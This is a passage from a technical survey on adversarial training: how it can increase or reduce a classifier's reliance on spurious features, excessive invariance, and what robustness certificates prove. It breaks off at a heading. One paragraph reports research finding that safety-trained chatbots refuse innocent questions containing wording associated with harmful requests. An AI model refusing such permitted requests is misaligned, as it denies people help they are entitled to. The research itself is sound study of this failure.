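In the three-feature example, a small perturbation could not distinguish the shape classifier from the background classifier because both features survived it. Adversarial training adds a further problem because it changes which features a network learns. If it makes the background more useful relative to the animal, the trained networks will pass the robustness test while relying on the background more than before.

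Many researchers had expected adversarial training to reduce reliance on spurious features. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) describes the argument that adversarial noise and misleading backgrounds are both spurious, so a network that learns to withstand one should also rely less on the other. But the paper also gives a reason this can fail, which is that the perturbations don't target spurious features any more than intended ones. In the same year, Moayeri and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does in a linear model and then looked for the same effect in image classifiers.

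### Why a spurious feature helps against an adversary

The model predicts a number Y from a list of features X, which follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The true relation is Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W, where W is noise with variance σ_w². The spurious features have zero weight in θ* but are correlated with the core features. An adversary may add any δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε to the features to maximize the squared error.

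If the model uses weights θ, the perturbation moves its prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. The adversary can make this as large as ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and can choose the sign that adds to the existing error. The worst squared error on one input is therefore (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)². Averaging over the data gives the adversarial loss in closed form:

L(θ) = (1 − 2/π) σ_θ² + ( √(2/π) σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q )²

Here σ_θ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) + σ_w² is the ordinary mean squared error. When ε is zero, the loss is σ_θ², and the best weights are θ*, which ignore the spurious features. When ε is positive, the loss also penalizes a large ‖θ‖_q, and using a spurious feature can help keep that norm small.

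How much it helps depends on the adversary's norm. ‖θ‖_q is the largest absolute weight against an ℓ1 adversary, the Euclidean length of the weights against an ℓ2 adversary, and the sum of their absolute values against an ℓ∞ adversary. For a model with one core feature and one spurious feature that tracks it closely, the table shows how far each adversary can move the prediction per unit of budget.

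| Core weight | Spurious weight | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 (feature three times as large) | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

If a model uses only the core feature, the adversary can use its whole budget on that feature. Dividing the weight between the core and spurious features forces an ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary to spread its budget, so the prediction moves less. Dividing the weight doesn't help against an ℓ∞ adversary, which can change every feature by ε at once, unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. A feature three times as large needs only a third of the weight to make the same contribution, so changing it by ε moves the prediction a third as much.

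Using the spurious feature increases the ordinary error, because it tracks the core feature imperfectly. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero shows when using it still lowers that loss. Let the core feature have standard deviation 1 and the spurious feature standard deviation s, with correlation ρ between them. Against an ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary, any positive budget gives the spurious feature some weight, because the first small amount of weight on it barely changes ‖θ‖_q. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, a unit of weight on either feature adds the same amount to ‖θ‖_q, but a unit on the spurious feature reduces the error ρs times as much as a unit on the core feature. The spurious feature therefore gets weight only if ρs is greater than 1. With a correlation of 0.8, s must be greater than 1.25.

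Moayeri and colleagues confirmed the pattern numerically in a model with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 training, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the budget. Under ℓ1 training, this share levels off at three fifths, the proportion of features that are spurious, because a penalty on the largest weight pushes all the weights towards the same size. Under ℓ∞ training, the spurious features got no weight until the researchers increased the scale of those features. When the researchers then disturbed the correlations, models trained on all five features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core two.

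The model treats core and spurious features as separate inputs. This is reasonable for an animal and its background, but not for an animal and its colour, for example. The model also describes the goal of adversarial training rather than what a network learns from a finite set of photographs.

### Twenty image classifiers

To test real networks, Moayeri and colleagues used ten ResNet18s and ten ResNet50s that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The ten networks of each architecture covered five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Standard networks of both sizes served as baselines.

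Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy (from 75.8% to 56.1% for the ResNet50 with the largest ℓ2 budget), so the researchers divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions damage object and background alike. Adversarially trained networks had a lower ratio on ObjectNet, which contains photos people took of household objects in their own homes.

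Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to ObjectNet's unusual backgrounds, but its unusual viewpoints could explain part of it. The ratio is also a rougher correction than effective robustness, because standard networks with lower accuracy may also keep a smaller share of it on ObjectNet.

Two datasets that change only the background give cleaner evidence. ImageNet-9 groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes each object onto a new background. In one version, the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other, it comes from an image of a random class. The two versions look equally artificial, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network depends on the background matching the object. The ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were random, compared with 9.7% for the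 standard ResNet50. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had larger absolute gaps than their baselines, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did.

The Waterbirds dataset contains land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land and water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer on this dataset, and compared accuracy on test images with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap than their baseline. On both datasets, the gaps grew almost steadily with the training budget.

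They also measured sensitivity directly by adding noise to either the object or the background and comparing the losses in accuracy. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training both made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ℓ2 training had this effect. The researchers conjecture that with 1,000 classes, many of which share similar backgrounds, a small change to a background is enough to associate it with the wrong class. The spurious features would then have a small scale, and the linear model would predict no effect for ℓ∞ training. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred the scale from the result rather than measuring it.

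The ℓ2 finding is solid. It recurred in Wide ResNets and five other architectures, and tests that use quite different methods agree on it. It is less clear whether it happens for the reason the linear model gives. Adversarially trained networks make less use of fine detail, and a network that can no longer detect the texture of a bird's feathers may depend more on the water because it has fewer other features to use. The evidence for ℓ∞ training is mixed. In some Wide ResNets, ℓ∞ training even seemed to reduce reliance on the background, which Moayeri and colleagues say their theory does not explain.

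### A colour cue that raises robust accuracy

The linear model also implies that a spurious correlation can make a network more robust, as long as the correlation still holds in the test data. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues added a colour cue to CIFAR-10. They tinted each image red or green by raising that colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Red was the matching tint for five of the classes, and green for the other five. They varied the ratio of matching to mismatched images from 1:1, where the tint carries no information about the class, to 19:1. They trained ResNet18s in the ordinary way and attacked them on test images with the same mixture of tints.

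The stronger the colour cue, the more accurate the network was, because the tint narrows ten classes down to five. The cue helped even more under attack, where the difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest cue was up to four times as large as without an attack. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them gave the same result. When the researchers fine-tuned and attacked networks on the two versions of ImageNet-9, matching natural backgrounds also raised accuracy under attack more than ordinary accuracy in nearly all cases.

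A tint of 0.25 is about eight times a typical ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an adversary can weaken it but not erase it, which makes it a robust feature in the terms of Ilyas and colleagues. In this experiment, higher robustness is evidence of greater reliance on a spurious feature, and someone who chose among these networks by robust accuracy would pick the one trained on the most misleading data.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

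In the regression model, ordinary training gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training can only increase their weight or leave it at zero. Real networks use backgrounds even without adversarial training, so adversarial training could also reduce their reliance on them. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, a January 2026 analysis by Yipei Wang, Zhaoying Pan and Xiaoqian Wang, studies a model that uses spurious features even under ordinary training.

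Their model has two classes, +1 and −1, and two features. The core feature is centred at μ₁ for one class and −μ₁ for the other. The spurious feature is centred at ±μ₂, and its sign matches the class with probability ζ. Both features vary around their centres, so even the core feature sometimes misleads, and an ordinary classifier does best by using both. The separability of feature n is

mₙ = μₙᵀ Σₙ⁻¹ μₙ

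where Σₙ is the feature's covariance. For a feature that is a single number, this is the squared mean divided by the variance. A feature centred at ±1 has a separability of 1 if its variance is 1, and of 4 if its variance is 0.25, because the two groups then overlap less. A larger value means that a classifier can read the feature more reliably.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the classifier does. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a two-stage procedure. They fit a classifier to the original data and perturb every training point once, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin. They then fit a new classifier to the perturbed points. To measure distributional robustness, they test both classifiers on unperturbed data in which the spurious feature matches the class only half the time. If the new classifier does better on this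 data, the perturbations have reduced its reliance on the spurious feature.

Under ℓ2 perturbations, the new classifier generally did worse. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, distributional robustness improved across a wide range of separabilities when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was severe, robustness improved if the core feature was more separable than the spurious feature and worsened if the spurious feature was more separable.

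A rough calculation with the averages shows why. An ℓ∞ perturbation shifts both features by ε against the correct class, so the core feature's average agreement with the class falls from μ₁ to μ₁ − ε, and the spurious feature's falls from (2ζ − 1)μ₂ to (2ζ − 1)μ₂ − ε. With μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the core feature loses a tenth of its average. If the spurious feature matches the class 60% of the time (ζ = 0.6), its average falls from 0.4 to 0.3, a loss of a quarter. If it matches 95% of the time (ζ = 0.95), its average falls from 1.8 to 1.7, which is proportionally less than the core feature loses. An ℓ2 perturbation instead shifts each feature in proportion to the weight the classifier gives it, so if the classifier relies mostly on the core feature, the perturbation damages that feature most.

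The comparison between (2ζ − 1)μ₂ and μ₁ has the same form as the threshold in the regression model. In both models, ℓ∞ training favors the spurious feature when its size times its correlation strength exceeds the core feature's size.

Wang, Pan and Wang checked their results by training linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic Gaussian data, both in two stages and with ordinary step-by-step adversarial training, and the two methods agreed. They didn't test photographs or deep networks, and they say that separability is hard to measure in real data. Their theoretical plots also set every variance to 1, so a more separable feature is always a larger one, and the plots can't show whether separability matters apart from scale.

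### Tests on other data and larger models

*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on two types of distribution shift. In a correlation shift, a spurious feature such as a digit's colour no longer predicts the label as it did in training. In a diversity shift, the test images have a property that the training images lacked, such as a new drawing style.

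| Training method | Coloured digits (correlation) | NICO (correlation) | PACS (diversity) | Terra Incognita (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per domain | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

Ordinary adversarial training did slightly worse under correlation shift and no worse under diversity shift, although most of these differences are within the margin of error. The large difference is in the last row, where Xin and colleagues computed a single perturbation for all the images from one domain, such as all photographs taken on grass. A shared perturbation can't match the outline of each cat, so it mostly attacks the grass the images have in common. This works because somebody has already sorted the images by setting, and these domain labels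 provide information about what is spurious that a norm can't provide.

Adversarial training can also stop a network from relying on a shortcut if the budget is large enough to erase it. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images in which one altered pixel identified the class, then tested them on clean images. Standard training gave 15.6% accuracy, because the networks had learned the pixel instead of the object. Training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 raised this to 43.3%, and a budget of 2 raised it to 73.7%, as high as the same training achieved without the shortcut. The largest possible change to one colour pixel has an ℓ2 size of √3, or about 1.7, so a budget of 2 can always erase the shortcut. ℓ∞ training worked less well, as expected, because a typical ℓ∞ budget allows only a slight change to any one pixel.

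Studies from 2025 and 2026 that use real data have mostly measured accuracy under a distribution shift without identifying the spurious feature. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on clean recordings of single birds and tested them on noisy recordings from fixed microphones in the field. ℓ∞ training raised average precision from 0.38 to 0.41 in one architecture and to 0.42 in another, averaged over seven test sets. The gains tended to be larger where the field recordings differed more from the training data.

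This is a counterexample to the idea that adversarial training always harms distributional robustness, but it is weaker evidence about intended features. The recordings differ in equipment and noise, but they don't break any known spurious correlation. The training also perturbed the network's weights, which may account for part of the gain on new recordings. And the networks hardly became robust. Under attacks on their output at half the training budget, every one scored below 0.01 on a scale where 1 means no damage.

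Gains were larger on medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that adversarial training raised balanced accuracy on shifted data from 24.9% to 45.8% for PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% for OctMNIST. PneumoniaMNIST was an exception. The paper attributes the standard networks' failures to their reliance on non-robust features, and networks that used only such features failed in much the same way. The unreliable features seem to have been ones that a small perturbation could reverse, so adversarial training stopped the networks from relying on them. The same training would probably not stop a network from relying on a hospital's metal token in an X-ray, because the token is large and bright.

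Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, studied how a larger model, CLIP, becomes robust, using versions that other researchers had fine-tuned against ℓ∞ perturbations. They copied parts of a robust version into the standard one, starting from the input. Copying the first layer alone raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%, and adding the first attention module raised it to 80.7%, close to its maximum. The first layer had become a filter that suppresses fine detail. The attention module had shifted from the outlines and textures of objects to blank white areas, often in the background, and produced almost the same output for every image.

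A model can attend to a white background without using it to identify the object. Nie and colleagues think that white areas act as a stable anchor because small perturbations barely affect them, and that later layers still recognise the object from its overall form. Their own defence froze all of CLIP's weights and added only a blurring filter and a fixed signal in the first block. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, it had higher robust accuracy than one of the fine-tuned versions. The layers that combine evidence about objects and settings kept their original weights, so any tendency in them to associate cows with grass is probably still there.

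Safety training for chatbots offers a looser parallel. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models trained to refuse harmful requests also learn to refuse in response to harmless wording in those requests, so they turn down innocent questions that contain it. The linear theory does not apply here because there is no norm or perturbation budget. But here too, training against one kind of failure strengthened the model's reliance on a feature that its designers would not accept as a reason for the answer.

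### What decides the direction

| Condition | More reliance on the spurious feature | Less reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Norm used in training | ℓ1 or ℓ2, when the budget cannot erase the feature | ℓ∞, when the other conditions favour the core feature |
| Scale | Spurious feature large compared with the core feature and the budget | Spurious feature small enough for the budget to reverse |
| Separability | Spurious feature easier to read | Core feature easier to read |
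| Strength of the correlation | Spurious feature almost always matches the label | Spurious feature often fails to match it |

The conditions interact, so no single row is enough to answer the question. In Waterbirds, the backgrounds match the label 95% of the time and fill most of the image, and ℓ2 training increased reliance on them every time. The one-pixel cue matched the label at least as reliably, but ℓ2 training with a large enough budget eliminated its effect.

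Anyone evaluating a network can find out which norm its developers used, and can estimate the strength of a correlation once someone has labelled the backgrounds. Scale and separability are harder to determine because they depend on how the network represents a background, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either in photographs. The theory therefore can't yet predict whether adversarial training will make a particular network rely more or less on spurious features. If someone has already identified a spurious feature, they can test the network's reliance on it directly by swapping the feature between classes and measuring the loss of accuracy. If nobody has identified the feature, high robust accuracy could mean either that training removed it or that the network has come to depend on it.

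## Robustness to changes that should alter the answer

In the robustness tests described so far, a model passes if it keeps its answer when the input changes. This is right only if the correct answer stays the same. If someone paints over a cow in a photograph and puts a horse in its place, a classifier that still answers "cow" has ignored what its designers wanted it to notice. This failure to change an answer when the correct answer changes is called excessive invariance. The usual adversarial example causes the opposite failure, in which a change that should not matter alters the model's answer.

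Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built an image classifier that also runs backwards, so that every setting of its final layer corresponds to exactly one image. In the ImageNet version, 1,000 numbers in that layer are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They took the scores from one photograph and the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. A gradient search found images like this for an ordinary ResNet-152.

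These networks had no robustness training, so excessive invariance can arise without it. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it to the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. In one test, they added a pixel to each handwritten training digit at a position that indicated its class. An ordinary network made no training errors but misclassified 74% of test digits that lacked the pixel. A modified loss, which penalises any information about the class in the numbers the classifier ignores, cut the error of their reversible network from 57% to 35%.

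### The trouble with a fixed budget

Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on how much an image could change. Tramèr and colleagues added one, because without a limit the attack on a classifier's final answer is trivial. An attacker starting from an 8 could substitute any unaltered 3 that the model misclassifies as an 8. In their definition, the altered image must lie within the perturbation budget of an image the model classifies correctly, the oracle must assign the two images different classes, and the model must assign them the same class.

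Their argument concerns how well the norm matches human judgement. A distance measure is aligned with the oracle O if, for every image x,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

A distance measure is aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to x than any image with a different label. Any violation of this condition is called distance-oracle misalignment. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that moves x into another class.

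Suppose a picture of a 3 turns into a 5 at a distance of 2, while a slightly shifted copy, still obviously a 3, is at a distance of 4. With a perturbation budget of 1, robustness training gives no guarantee about the shifted 3, and the model may misread it. With a budget of 5, training teaches the model to answer "3" for both pictures, which is wrong for the 5. A budget of 3 is worse than either because it includes the 5 and leaves out the shifted 3.

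The argument is stronger for large budgets than for small ones. If the budget exceeds ε*(x), a model that is robust at x must be wrong about the 5. If the budget is smaller, the model may be right about everything, but its robustness doesn't guarantee that. A classifier that always agreed with the oracle would avoid both failures, but its robust accuracy would be poor whenever the budget was too large. So the argument limits what norm-bounded robustness can guarantee, but doesn't settle how good a classifier can be.

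A better distance measure would help, but anyone who had an aligned one could already classify every image perfectly by its nearest labelled neighbour. A perfect classifier could also be used to build an aligned measure, by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't.

Alignment is a demanding standard because it requires any two cats to be closer to each other than any cat is to any dog. No pixel norm comes close to meeting it for photographs. The practical question is whether ε*(x) is smaller than the perturbation budgets people use.

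### Altered digits and forty judges

Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that norm-bounded training makes classifiers more vulnerable to changes that should alter the answer. Tramèr and colleagues later tested this with human judges. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large perturbations.

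For each of 100 test digits, a program rotated, shifted and resized training digits from other classes to find a close match. It then moved each pixel of the test digit towards the match by at most ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.4 can turn a black pixel dark grey. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

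| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| A few pixels changed by any amount, automatic | 55% |

The successful alterations in the last row changed about 26 of a digit's 784 pixels on average. Perturbations within these budgets can change the correct answer, contrary to the standard assumption.

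Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the relabelled digits. On those altered automatically within 0.3, an undefended network matched the human labels 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget matched none of them. This comparison uses only about 21 digits, of which even the undefended network got only roughly seven right. But the pattern recurred at 0.4, where the undefended network matched the human labels 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% robust accuracy at that budget by the usual measure, matched them 8% of the time.

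Networks trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often, even on alterations larger than the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to label-changing alterations of 0.3 and above, and even training at budgets below 0.1 increased this vulnerability. Ordinary robustness, by contrast, hardly extends beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but 7% at 0.4.

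The most striking case is a network certified to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under every perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched those given by human judges only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-altered digits, its labels matched the judges' 12% of the time.

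We should expect roughly these low scores from a network that behaves as certified. People relabelled 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-altered ones, so a network that never changed its answer would agree with them about 63% and 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the digits' original labels. The 12% comes from digits that a researcher deliberately altered to change their class, so it doesn't estimate the network's accuracy on altered digits in general.

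### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network that ignores changes turning a 3 into a 5 can still do well on ordinary 3s and 5s. The training data are consistent with an overly robust network as long as they contain no two images of different classes within the perturbation budget of each other. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an endless supply of them might never include the altered digits from the study. To do well on new test digits, the network also needs an overly robust feature, one that predicts the label in the dataset and keeps predicting that label under perturbations large enough to change the correct answer.

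They illustrate this with an artificial task. Each input has a hidden class z, either +1 or −1, and the following features:

- x₁ = z/2, and its sign is the correct answer by definition
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
- many faint features, each centred at z/√d with variance k, where d is their number

The constant k controls how informative the other features are. In the real world, k might be 100, so x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. Collecting a dataset tends to remove odd cases. Tramèr and colleagues model this by lowering k to just above 1. At k = 1.1, x₂ matches the class 95.5% of the time.

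An adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁, which is only 0.5 from zero, but not the sign of x₂. Ignoring a small rate of labelling errors in the model, a classifier that uses only x₂ has 95.5% robust accuracy on the dataset. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 0%, even though it classifies every input correctly, altered or not. The x₂ classifier scores 0% when measured against the correct answers for the altered inputs, because the adversary can always give x₁ and x₂ opposite signs.

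For the same reason, the background classifier did well at a budget of 1.5 in the earlier three-feature example. At a budget this large, a classifier that uses the spurious feature scores higher on a robustness test than one that uses the intended feature, so an evaluator who chose the more robust classifier would always choose the wrong one.

MNIST seems to contain such features. Tramèr and colleagues suggest one, the number of pixels brighter than one half. Within MNIST, this count is a fairly good sign of an 8 and withstands perturbations of 0.4, though it is presumably a weak sign of an 8 outside the dataset. The certified network is better evidence, because its 87% guarantee on test digits would be impossible unless something in the images predicted the original label under every perturbation of that size.

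Data augmentation is a partial remedy. In the artificial task, designers who know that only x₁ matters could randomise the other features during training, leaving only x₁ useful. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an adversary that first rotated and shifted each digit slightly and then added an ℓ∞ perturbation. High robust accuracy at large budgets became harder to reach, as expected if the labels at those budgets are often wrong. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than networks trained without augmentation, but at large budgets they still did worse than an undefended network. Augmentation also requires someone to know in advance which changes a classifier should ignore.

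*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) still reported no method that improved resistance to invariance-based attacks while preserving ordinary adversarial robustness.

### Smaller budgets and natural images

MNIST budgets are unusually large. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10 and half that for ImageNet, so the problem might disappear there. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) give the best theoretical support for this possibility in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is 0.212, almost seven times the usual budget. They also prove that if different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate under every perturbation of size up to r. An image moved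 by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other.

This is a good reply to the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy on benchmark images. It doesn't show that changes within a given budget preserve the correct label, because it measures distances between images in the dataset, and an adversary can produce images that aren't in it. Yang and colleagues found a minimum distance of 0.737 for MNIST, more than twice 0.3, yet people relabelled 21% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by at most 0.3. A wide gap between classes in the data allows an overly robust network to fit the data.

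*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* treats CIFAR-10 perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible, but says that perturbations of 16/255 change the oracle label for some images and those of 32/255 change it for many. At 16/255, adversarial training may require the network to answer "frog" for a picture that has started to look like a deer. Standard adversarial training at this budget lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 65%, compared with 81% at 8/255. For strongly perturbed images, the paper's method instead trains the network towards a mixture of its answer for the original and its answer for an even more perturbed version, so its answer can partly reflect the change.

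Even attacks limited to 8/255 can change what people see in an image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to name the object in each of the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that the network misclassified. The researchers called an image invalid unless at least two of the four named the original class or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and the rest showed no clear object. Three raters from the research team are a weak panel, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to name even before an attack.

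*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes similar cases from CIFAR-100. An attack within 8/255 made a classifier label a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly picked the same labels. This evidence is anecdotal because it covers only two images, and Fort helped design the classifier.

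These studies show that a perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can change an image's oracle label. They don't show excessive invariance, because the network changed its answer in every case, and was sometimes right to. Bartoldson and colleagues did not check whether the network also kept its answer on images that people would label differently. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images on which the network kept the original label, and so estimated that people would score about 90% on the whole benchmark. If some of those images had come to look like a different class, the network was excessively invariant on them and its answers were wrongly counted as correct. A future network that scored well above 90% might also get part of its score by keeping labels that people would change.

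On ImageNet, the perturbations known to change people's answers are mostly well above the usual budgets. Gaziv and colleagues used perturbations up to ten times the training budget. These perturbations worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing times don't explain their effect. Tramèr and colleagues still expect problems with any dataset that contains small objects, because a small ℓ2 perturbation can cover one. They also cite a patterned ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

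Training with a small perturbation budget also doesn't give a network the category boundaries people use. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, the four classifiers that matched people's choices only at chance had all been trained at 4/255. The experiment used generated images with no original label, so it can't show whether the mismatch came from too much invariance or too much sensitivity.

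Some evidence seems to point the other way. Engstrom and colleagues found that it is hard to make a robust network represent two different-looking photographs alike, and Feather and colleagues found that a robust network's metamers are easier to recognise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) likewise reports that people were better at classifying images that a robust ResNet-50 treats as equivalent than the corresponding images for a standard ResNet-50, although the advantage shrank when the search varied deeper layers. Tramèr and colleagues regard such results as compatible with theirs. Robustness at too large a budget forces the final answer to ignore a meaningful change, but it implies nothing about the earlier layers, so a network could represent the difference between a 3 and a 5 there and still answer "3" to both.

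### Edits that reverse the meaning of a text

Text allows a cleaner test because replacing a word with its antonym often reverses the correct answer. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, used the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with SAFER, a method that randomly substitutes synonyms in the training sentences and can certify robustness to such substitutions. They attacked the models by substituting synonyms, which should not change the answer, and by replacing single words with antonyms, which usually should.

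| Model and training | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| BERT, SAFER | 11% | 63% |
| BERT, ordinary adversarial training | 22% | 57% |
| BERT, balanced | 26% | 34% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 31% | 56% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 10% | 67% |

An antonym attack succeeds when the model keeps its old answer. Some antonyms don't change the correct answer, so these rates overstate the failures, but this applies equally to every row. SAFER made both models fail less often on synonym attacks but more often on antonym attacks. Ordinary adversarial training (third row) avoided this trade-off, reducing synonym failures without increasing antonym failures. The balanced method pulls a sentence's representation towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. It reduced both kinds of failure compared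 with ordinary training, but its improvement on synonyms was less than half of SAFER's. Like data augmentation, it relies on people to specify which changes matter.

Larger language models also miss changes that matter. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two slightly edited versions of each of 279 competition problems. Both versions had a different answer from the original, but the original method failed on only one of them. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the versions where the old method still worked and 78% of the versions where it failed. Some of that drop must be due to the problems being harder. However, in a sample of 20 errors, the researchers attributed about 40% to the model reusing a memorised method or assumption. All 18 models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores describe an earlier generation.

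*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) comp
ares harmless and meaningful edits to programming problems, using six models from mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Ismailov and Asanova swapped words such as "max" and "min", then ran the model's program on tests for the original problem. The program passed in 46% of cases, so the model had solved the original problem instead of the edited one. The other 54% is an upper limit on how often the models adapted, because a program can also fail the original tests by being wrong. Three variants built for longer reasoning were no more sensitive to the swapped words than the ordinary models.

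The same models looked extremely robust to missing text. When the researchers deleted 90% of the problem description, 85% of programs still passed. The function's descriptive name remained in the prompt and was often enough to identify the original problem. Replacing that name with a neutral word lowered the pass rate after deletions to 65% and the rate at which models overlooked a swapped word from 46% to 34%. Part of the models' robustness to missing text therefore came from a cue that also led them to ignore a changed instruction.

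## What a robustness certificate proves

A failed attack leaves open whether a better one would succeed. A certificate settles the question for one set of inputs, which is why some researchers hope to build safe AI on proofs instead of tests. For a classifier f, an input x and a distance R, it is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R

Both sides of this equation are outputs of the same model, and the correct label does not appear in it, so the proof is equally valid when the output is wrong. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. To certify correctness, a method would need the true answer for every new input, and they know of no method that comes close to having it.

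The proof also covers only inputs within R of x. A second photograph of the same cow, from a step to the left, usually lies far outside that distance and needs its own certificate. The equation does not identify the features that produced the output or the system's goal. For example, a chess program that provably plays the same move when one pixel of the board's image changes could be playing to win or to lose.

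In the earlier three-feature example, the certified ℓ∞ radius on every image is just under 1 for the shape classifier and just under 2 for the background classifier. The background classifier uses the spurious feature, yet it has the larger radius even on the one image in twenty where the background matches the wrong class.

A model can also be robust without anyone being able to prove it. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, deciding exactly whether an answer is stable within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. Practical methods instead prove that the answer is stable within a distance that may be much smaller than the true limit, so a small certified distance is weak evidence that the model is fragile.

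### Randomised smoothing

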